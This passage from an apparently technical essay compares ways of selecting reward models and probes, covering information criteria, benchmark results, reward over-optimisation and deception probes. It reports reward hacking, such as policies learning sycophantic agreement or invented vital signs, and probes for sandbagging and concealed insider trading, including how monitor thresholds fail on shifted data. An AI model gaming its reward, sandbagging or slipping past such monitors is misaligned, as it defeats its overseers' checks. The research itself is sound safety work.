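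At these sample sizes, both criteria keep almost any real effect. In the French data, an answer longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52%. Even BIC, the stricter criterion, would not remove a length bias, because the raters really do favor longer answers.

Deleting the length term by hand would not remove the bias either, because the estimates for correlated features would then include the effect of length. In the French data, the estimate for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues added length and measures of language, so the higher estimate had included the effects of other properties. Arenas usually correct for this by including the style features when fitting and leaving them out when ranking. AIC or BIC can help decide which terms to include in the fit, but whether a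 term should count towards the score is a separate decision.

That decision is not always easy, because longer answers may win by being more complete. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 language models by at least ten ranks, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. Adjusting for length is also harder with a reward head, because thousands of activations probably already encode length, and the fit cannot cleanly separate their contribution from that of an explicit length term.

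### Repeated raters and prompts

The thresholds above assume 80,000 independent pairs, but one person usually judges many pairs, and several pairs often share a prompt. Suppose 400 raters judged 200 pairs each. On average, they picked the longer response in 50% of pairs, but this share varied between raters with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Two judgements by the same rater then have a correlation of about 0.05.

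Survey statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is their correlation. Here the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, so the 80,000 pairs give only as much information about the average preference on length as about 7,300 independent pairs. If the sample happens to include too many raters who like long answers, their votes look like strong evidence, because the formulas count each rater's 200 votes as independent. AIC would keep the useless length parameter about 67% of the time instead of 16%, and BIC would keep it about 31% of the time instead of less than 0.1%.

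Replacing 80,000 with 7,300 in BIC's formula would barely help, since ln n would fall only from 11.3 to 8.9. The error is in the log-likelihood gain, which is about 11 times too large. With the gain divided by 11, the longer response would have to win 50.8% of the time under AIC and 51.7% under BIC.

Repeated prompts have the same effect. Ten pairs per prompt with a correlation of 0.1 would nearly halve the effective number of pairs. No single effective n applies to a whole data set, because the correlation depends on the feature. For example, raters may differ far more in their taste for length than in their dislike of factual errors. Cross-validation that leaves out all of a rater's judgements together, or all the pairs for a prompt, is a simple safeguard.

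Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals treat votes as independent and cannot account for users who voted more than once. If these repeat votes inflated the statistic for the ten interactions just over threefold, AIC would reject them too.

### Linear heads on frozen features

Anyone who fits only a linear head must first choose the frozen language model that supplies the features. Liu and colleagues list the number of features for several models, including 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A head on the 70B model therefore has 4,096 more weights than one on the 7B model.

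With 80,000 pairs, those extra weights must improve the average log-probability by 0.05 nats per pair under AIC and 0.29 under BIC. If the smaller head typically gives the preferred response a probability of 58%, the larger head needs 61% to be selected under AIC and 77% under BIC. BIC would also rank the larger head below coin-tossing unless its typical probability exceeded 89%, which is hard to reach when raters often disagree. In practice, BIC would select the smaller language model almost regardless of how good the larger one's features were.

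The penalty also depends on the number of features, which is a poor measure of their quality. LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B both supply 4,096 features, so AIC and BIC would compare their reward heads by training fit alone. Testing on a few thousand held-out pairs, with raters and prompts that don't appear in the training data, would be a better way to compare the models in both cases.

### How developers choose fine-tuned reward models

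When developers fine-tune the whole network, neither AIC nor BIC can rank the candidates, because the penalty for the number of parameters is larger than any gain from a perfect fit. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead compared candidate reward models mainly by accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores a better response above a worse one. They trained the models on 82,000 preference pairs, after removing from one source the pairs that raters had judged about equal. They tried longer training, but a single epoch gave the best results.

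Several of these choices were between networks of equal size. A reward model built on Qwen3-14B scored at most 91.7%, while one built on the older Qwen2.5-14B scored 93.2%. At 72 billion parameters, a network that had already been trained on 15 million other preference pairs scored 94.1%, but the ordinary version overtook it with further training, reaching 95.2%.

Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best one. Most good candidates score above 90%, so the benchmark may not be hard enough to distinguish between them.

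Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

Larger reward models did not always score higher. Among the models Malik and colleagues trained with their own methods, the best with 70 billion parameters scored 76.1 and the best with 8 billion scored 72.8. But the top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2, has only 8 billion parameters and scored 84.1. Scores also depended on the training data. Skywork's data helped most with safety and with staying on topic, data from the Tulu project helped with factual accuracy, and combining them improved the average score for every base model.

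### What a benchmark score predicts

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found was for this task. Factual accuracy had the highest correlation of the six domains. The overall figure covers 113 reward models of very different quality, so it is more useful for rejecting weak models than for choosing among the top five.

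Accuracy is naturally connected to best-of-N performance, because only the order of the scores matters and the responses do not change in reaction to them. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences also matters, and the policy changes throughout training. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 scored by a model trained directly on the same preference data without a reward model.

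The reward model's lineage had a larger effect. The policy was a Tulu model, and the reward models that trained it badly despite high benchmark scores were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama network, so the mismatch came only from their later training. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

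### Larger reward models

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of size by training reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference pairs, then using each to train the same policy, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2%. The largest reward model also produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, when the scoring corrected for length and formatting. On a mathematics competition, that policy scored about three percentage points higher than the one trained with the smallest reward model. Scores on coding tasks differed by no more than one point.

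A penalty per parameter would have favored the smallest model over the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model has 65 billion more parameters, and the penalty for them would far exceed any possible gain in fit on 82,000 pairs. But the extra parameters mostly hold what the network learned in pretraining, not patterns fitted to the preference pairs, so they add far less overfitting than AIC's penalty assumes. Simple held-out accuracy identified the right candidate in this case.

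The smallest reward model appears to have relied more on style. The policy trained with it did much worse on ArenaHard once the scoring corrected for style, and its responses grew longer during training. Response lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

A separate set of runs with the smallest reward model shows the same problem. Limiting extreme rewards let training continue for 950 steps before it became unstable, compared with 550 without the limit. The ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen an improvement, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The fall is small and may be noise, but the gap between the two scores more than doubled.

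The experiment used one family of networks and one policy, so it doesn't show that 72 billion parameters are always better than 7 billion. Skywork's small model shows that better data can outweigh size. A large reward model also takes more compute at every training step, and a builder may reasonably accept a slightly worse policy to save that compute. But this reason for choosing a smaller model has nothing to do with the number of preference pairs.

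### The spread of scores

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. But reinforcement learning compares several responses from the policy and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If their scores are nearly equal, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training time to reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so this lower bound doubles when the variance falls by a factor of eight. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, neither of which holds in practice.

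Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and pairs from a public data set. A sixth ranked every response correctly but gave scores in a narrow range. The table shows four of the six models and the true reward, with all scores converted to a common scale.

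| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on public pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on public pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the imperfect reward models. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on the public pairs. An average of variance and accuracy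 had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, so a value of 0.83 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the sixth model, which Razin and colleagues constructed to be accurate and slow. They note that the relationship between accuracy and the gain is not always negative and can vary with the reward models considered. The experiment shows that accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

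High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. This may partly explain why lineage mattered in the runs by Malik and colleagues. One domain of *RewardBench 2* tests for useful spread. Each question has several correct answers, and a reward model scores well if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

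The log-likelihood captures some of this. If someone divides every score by ten, accuracy stays the same, but a score gap of 2 becomes 0.2 and the predicted probability falls from 88% to 55%. AIC and BIC would therefore reflect that the scores had become too small. But developers often rescale rewards before training, which undoes a uniform change. Rescaling doesn't change how widely the scores vary on the policy's responses relative to other text, and a log-likelihood on an existing data set doesn't measure that. Developers can check it without new labels by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy, scoring them and computing the variance.

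### Better fit, weaker policy

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) provides another comparison between fit and results. The paper's reward model reads a few example preferences before it scores a response, so users can change its standards without retraining it. It outputs a score and a confidence level. During training, a penalty with strength λ keeps its predicted probabilities from becoming too extreme.

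Hong and colleagues compared two versions of it with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and with a verifier that checks each final answer against the correct one. They used each to train a small language model on mathematics. Before training, they measured how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the language model's answers. The last column gives the language model's accuracy on 500 test problems after training, up from 37.2% before.

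| Source of reward | Correlation with correctness | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | not applicable | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.663 | 51.4% |
| In-context model, λ = 0.5 | 0.685 | 50.2% |
| In-context model, λ = 0.1 | 0.691 | 53.8% |

The in-context model with λ = 0.5 fitted correctness better than the Bradley–Terry model, but the policy trained with it was slightly weaker. The λ = 0.5 model also had the best fit of the three reward models on another measure, which allows any rising curve between score and correctness instead of a straight line. Its fit was 0.461, against 0.459 for the version with λ = 0.1. Choosing by this measure would therefore have meant picking the reward model that produced the weakest policy.

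The verifier, which makes few mistakes, also trained a weaker policy than two of the three reward models. Low reward variance is one possible explanation, because a verifier gives every response to a problem the same reward when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

However, the difference between 51.4% and 50.2% is only six problems out of 500, and each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two policies' errors were independent, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 14,000 problems for a 1.2-point gap to reach two standard errors. They would also have needed repeated training runs to show that the gap came from the reward models and not from chance in training. Besides their type, the reward models differed in family and in size, with 8 billion parameters for the Bradley–Terry model and 4 billion for the in-context one.

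## Testing the choice under optimisation and on shifted data

AIC assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. A policy trained against a reward model produces data from a different source, so over-optimisation would remain a risk even if a penalty corrected perfectly for noise the reward model had fitted.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

Noise alone makes a policy improve less than its scores suggest, but it doesn't make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show this for a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting high scores selects partly for noise, so if the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. True quality falls only if the errors follow some other pattern.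 For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from optimising a learned reward function as regret, the gap between the trained policy's true reward and the best achievable. If the learned function's expected error on the data distribution is low enough, regret is guaranteed to be low. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow large regret, even when the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point.

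In an invented case with two responses, the good response has a true reward of 0 and the bad one has −1. The starting policy gives the bad response one time in a million. A reward model correctly scores the good response 0 but scores the bad one +1. Its expected squared error under the starting policy is only four in a million, yet a policy fully optimised against it always gives the bad response, which is the largest possible regret.

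The training data probably can't reveal this error. The bad response has an 85% chance of never appearing in 80,000 pairs, or 160,000 responses. A reward model of the same size that scored it −1 would then have the same likelihood, AIC and BIC.

A reward model can rank the bad response above the good one here only if its expected squared error is at least about one in a million, so a lower error prevents this mistake. If the bad response is rarer, the threshold falls but the damage stays the same. A language model gives most long responses a probability far below one in a billion, so no realistic data set brings the error under the threshold for all of them.

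Regularisation only delays the failure. Under the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(b × score), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger b means a weaker penalty. The bad response makes up 2.2% of the output at b = 10 and 77% at b = 15. If the reward model had scored it +2 instead of +1, it would make up 99.8% at b = 10.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a bound that separates the two causes:

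regret ≤ (b/2) × C × V.

V is the variance of the reward model's error on the distribution that supplied the labels. C is the coverage factor, the largest ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability in that distribution. The exact definition of C also covers policies trained on mixtures of the learned and true rewards. In the example at b = 15, V is four in a million but C is about 766,000. The bound is therefore 23, which is useless when the true rewards differ by only 1. A better fit to the preference data can lower V, but AIC and BIC contain no information about C.

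Dandapanthula and colleagues also measured the effect on a real language model, Qwen3.8-27B. They asked it trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and allowed only the correct answer or the user's. The model gave the user's answer 3.1% of the time. They then calculated the best policy at b = 4 under a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, and its error rate was 37.7%.

### True reward against distance from the starting policy

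Gao and his colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against each smaller model.

They measured distance by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the log of how much more probable each has become. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward followed

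R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and then declines. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the highest gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Gao and his colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

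β fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters. All the reward models in this test were trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, so the extra parameters made optimisation safer, yet a penalty per parameter would have counted against the larger models.

Gao and his colleagues found weak evidence for their hypothesis that two reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. This gives some support to ordinary held-out testing, but their reward models all belonged to one family and learned from the same source. The rule is less reliable across families, since some reward models scored well on *RewardBench 2* but gave poor results when used to train a policy of a different lineage.

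Later work has kept the general shape and added the role of data. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their theory, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Any policy within a divergence of K nats then satisfies

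gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. A policy should therefore move about ln(pM) nats, a distance that grows by only 2.3 nats when M increases tenfold. Moving less wastes information in the comparisons, and moving further risks over-optimisation.

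To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward models, which had 0.6 billion parameters, the predicted straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward. A line in ln M explained 99.0% and a line in √M explained 80%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

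These experiments selected and reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and another model again served as the ground truth. The formulas therefore describe how a reward model departs from its labels, but don't account for any difference between those labels and what people want.

### Weighting the likelihood towards the new data

In principle, a developer can correct a criterion for covariate shift, as Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In preference data, this means the policy writes different responses but raters would judge any given pair as before.

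Give each training example x the weight w(x), its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The weights average 1. An average over old examples, weighted in this way, equals an unweighted average over new ones, so

Σ w(xᵢ) ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

estimates the log-likelihood on the new data. AIC needs this change in its first term as well as a new penalty, because under covariate shift the ordinary training likelihood is no longer a good starting estimate. *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* (2015) found that the resulting bias can be large for models that leave out real effects.

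*Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) gives Shimodaira's criterion in a form that closely resembles Takeuchi's:

−2 Σ w(xᵢ) ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + 2 trace(I_w J_w⁻¹).

When the weights are also used to fit the model, J_w is the curvature matrix with each example weighted by w, and I_w is the matrix of slopes with each example weighted by w². With equal weights, the criterion reduces to Takeuchi's. If the weights are unrelated to the slopes and the model is true, the penalty is k times the average squared weight. Weights that average 1 but have an average square of 5 therefore raise the penalty from 1 to 5 nats per parameter.

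Weighting may not be worth this drawback. Shimodaira proved that in large samples the full weights are best if the model is wrong and equal weights are best if it is true. When the model is true, every example helps estimate the same parameters, so unequal weights waste data. For moderate samples the best weights lie in between, and the criterion can be used to choose them.

*Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* illustrates the trade-off with experiments on five small data sets. Full weighting lowered the error rate on three of them and raised it on the other two. The rate fell from 33.5% to 22.1% on a data set about credit applications, for example. The results varied a lot between trials.

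*Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (Iba and Yano, 2021) extends the idea to singular models. It generalises WAIC so that the likelihood used to fit a model can differ from the one used to judge it. The criterion needs only one set of posterior draws, but it still relies on the old examples for information about the new distribution, and very few of them may be useful.

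### How many pairs the weights leave

When a few examples carry most of the weight, a weighted average is only as precise as an unweighted average of a much smaller sample. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For large n this is n divided by the average squared weight. The average of w² over the old distribution equals the average of w over the new one. By Jensen's inequality, that is at least e raised to the new distribution's average of ln w, which is the KL divergence. Therefore

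n_eff ≤ n e^(−KL).

At a divergence of 10 nats, 80,000 examples are worth fewer than 4.

Preference pairs lose their value even faster. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a pair's weight multiplies the probability ratios of both responses. If the policy writes both, the distribution of pairs moves twice as far as the policy does. So 80,000 pairs are worth fewer than 4 once the policy is 5 nats from its start, and less than one at 10 nats.

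Best-of-16 selection is much milder. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists a bound that puts its KL divergence at no more than ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.8 nats. The selection multiplies a response's probability by 16u¹⁵, where u is the share of responses that score lower. The average squared weight is 256/31, or 8.3, so 80,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 9,700 if each concerns a single response. If each example is a pair of responses that were both chosen by best-of-16, the effective sample size is about 1,170.

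For mild selection, a weighted criterion is possible but rarely worthwhile. Fitting a 4,096-parameter reward head with the full pair weights would raise the penalty to 68 nats per parameter, or about 280,000 nats in total. That is five times the most that any head could gain on 80,000 pairs. A developer could fit without the weights and use them only for evaluation, but labelling 1,170 new pairs of winners would give about as much information as reweighting all 80,000 old pairs.

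Ordinary held-out accuracy remains a reasonable guide under best-of-16 sampling, because this sampling can't make any response more than 16 times as common. For example, a response with a one-in-a-million chance of being generated has less than a 16-in-a-million chance of being selected. This may be partly why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-16 results so well for Malik and colleagues.

After heavy training, the original comparison pairs contain almost no information about the policy's typical responses, and reweighting them cannot add any. Ackermann and his colleagues got better policies by retraining the reward model in stages on the original pairs, weighted for the current policy. On a summarisation task, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. But they had to flatten the weights almost completely, by capping the probability ratio at 10 and raising it to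 the power 0.001. No pair's weight could exceed 1.002, and a pair that had become 100 nats less probable still kept 90% of its weight.

About two-thirds of the improvement did not require reweighting. In single runs, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. A version that kept the original reward model but measured the KL penalty from a more recent policy reached 67.5%.

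### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and his colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of labelling divide the distance d equally, and α and β stay the same in each round, true reward is βd ln k higher than with a single round. Four rounds add 1.39βd. Each round requires more raters and another training run.

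Dandapanthula and his colleagues reduced this work by choosing which outputs to label before the main training run. Labelling the starting policy's outputs seldom reveals rare mistakes, so they drew from an "envelope", which takes the outputs of a policy already optimised against the current judge and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. In the trivia experiment, the error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels from the starting policy, but 2.1% after 256 from the envelope. Finding every answer that needed a label took more than 14,000 draws from the starting policy and about 450 from the envelope. The ratio of these two numbers is close to one over the rate of wrong answers, as their theory predicts.

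They also trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A larger Qwen model judged the notes. It rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
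| Labels from the starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The eight notes cost the same in both cases, so the difference came from which notes were chosen. However, GPT-5.6 Terra served as the reference instead of a physician, and the envelope's guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth.

### Ensembles and uncertainty discounts

An alternative that needs no new labels is to lower the reward where the reward model is unsure. The usual approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine them: take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

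Suppose three reward models score the bad response from the example at 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, and all score the good one at 0. The bad response's mean score is 0.43, so choosing by the mean still favours it, while choosing by the lowest score rejects it. If the bad response's scores are instead 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, choosing by the lowest score favours it too. Subtracting the variance from the mean hardly helps either, because the three reward models make similar errors and the variance is therefore small.

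Shared mistakes of this kind are the main known failure of ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially with noisy labels, but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but all members still shared some faults. The review also describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, and using that uncertainty to choose what to label worked no better than choosing at random.

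A single reward model can also supply an uncertainty estimate, through the Laplace approximation that underlies BIC. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that researchers usually apply it to a small part of the network, such as the linear head. For a response with features φ, the variance of the score is

φᵀ(H + δI)⁻¹φ,

where H is the curvature matrix, δ is the strength of weight decay and I is here the identity matrix.

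This formula shows why a complexity penalty misses the danger of flat directions, those with low curvature. Take δ = 10, as in the invented probe. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the effective number of parameters, so it barely changes the corrected AIC. Yet the weight in that direction has a variance of 0.099, nearly the 0.1 it would have with no data at all. In a direction with a curvature of 1,000, the variance is 0.001. Flat directions hardly affect scores on data like the training data, but if a policy changes its responses along one of them, the scores it receives will be mostly guesswork.

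*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a reasoning model closer to its reference policy during offline training, which uses a fixed data set, can amplify reward hacking when the model later trains on its own outputs. Developers often assume that this conservative approach makes the later training safer.

### Limits on divergence and trial runs

Most developers also limit how far the policy may move from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and his colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It reduced how far the policy moved but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

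A limit on KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. Within a limit of 2 nats, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 18%. Best-of-16 selection diverges almost as much but can raise it only to 16 in a million. Training can also increase the divergence through changes unrelated to reward. Gao and his colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve true reward and to over-optimise.

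A safe limit on divergence for one model does not carry over to others. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a training method that replaces the KL penalty with a reward for varied output. At similar divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse.

The remaining option is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and have people judge the results. This directly measures the value of the resulting policy, which is the standard that *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses, but it takes a lot of compute. For the 1-billion-parameter model that Ackermann and his colleagues used, training the reward model took 42 minutes on eight A100 GPUs and training the policy took 507 minutes.

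Short trials use less compute but may hide the differences that matter. In Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, α is nearly the same for reward models of every size, so the difference between two candidates is proportional to d ln d, which is about 17 times as large at d = 10 as at d = 2. Single trials are also noisy. Ackermann and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.7 points in the win rate over three runs of ordinary training, each with its own starting model and preference data. At that level of variation, two equally good reward models would typically differ by about 4 points after one run each.

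Best-of-n sampling is a sensible compromise as a first trial. A developer samples one pool of responses, scores it with every candidate reward model, and has people label only the top-scoring responses at several values of n. The developer can then drop the candidates whose chosen responses peak in true quality at a small n, and reserve full training runs for the two or three that remain.

### Probes on data from another source

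Shifted data is a milder problem for a probe than for a reward model. The requests a probe monitors differ from its training examples, but in ordinary use no model is being trained in a way that exploits the probe's errors. The builder often has labelled examples from one source and many unlabelled activations from another, which are the data required to compute a weighted criterion.

Cao, Imori and Ing (2025), in *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria*, developed one for linear regression with more features than examples. Their method adds features one at a time and caps very large weights. It then chooses the number of features m that minimises

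(1 + s(m + 1)d²) × weighted squared error,

where s is a constant. If the weights are not too extreme, d² is (ln p)/n for p features and n examples. With 65,536 autoencoder features and 1,000 examples, each added feature must reduce the error by about 1.1% times s. Cao, Imori and Ing proved that the method reaches the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate, even when the linear model is wrong. They require s to be large enough but give no value for it, so a user would have to set it by experiment.

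The number of activations is a greater obstacle. If the average of each of 4,096 independent activations shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, the divergences add up to 20 nats, and weighting reduces 80,000 examples to an effective sample size of less than one. If the probe reads only 100 directions, the same shift adds up to half a nat, and the effective sample size is 37% of the number of examples. Using fewer inputs can therefore make weighting practical, provided that the labels depend on the remaining inputs in the same way in both sources.

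*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses an unweighted reduction of this size to study deception probes. It trains logistic probes on responses from role-playing scenarios and tests them on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One kind of probe reads the full activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another reads only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations vary most. A third kind reads the same 100 directions but is trained on labels from the target data.

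This third probe helps locate the cause of a failure. If it detects deception well and the role-playing probe does not, the 100 directions contain the necessary information and the role-playing data led to the wrong weights. If both fail, the directions are inadequate. AIC and BIC computed on the role-playing data can't distinguish these cases, since neither uses target data. Two of the three test sets concern insider trading, so they provide fewer than three independent checks on how well a probe will work on other data.

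Many probe studies report AUC, which ignores the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm and so can hide failures on shifted data. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and average 0 for honest responses and 3 for deceptive ones. The AUC is 0.98, and a threshold with 1% false alarms catches 75% of the deceptive responses. On a new source where the deceptive average is only 2, the AUC falls to 0.92, but the same threshold catches just 37%. If instead every score rises by 1, the AUC doesn't change, but false alarms increase from 1% to 9%.

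Weighting can't repair a probe that relies on an accidental clue. The autoencoder feature that identified ChatGPT's texts by their final full stops would fail on a source where people also end with full stops. Weighting for covariate shift is valid only if the relation between the inputs and the label stays the same, and here it has changed. A builder with several labelled sources can test for this by training on one, choosing the layer and weight decay on another, and using separate parts of a third to set the threshold and report the detection rate.
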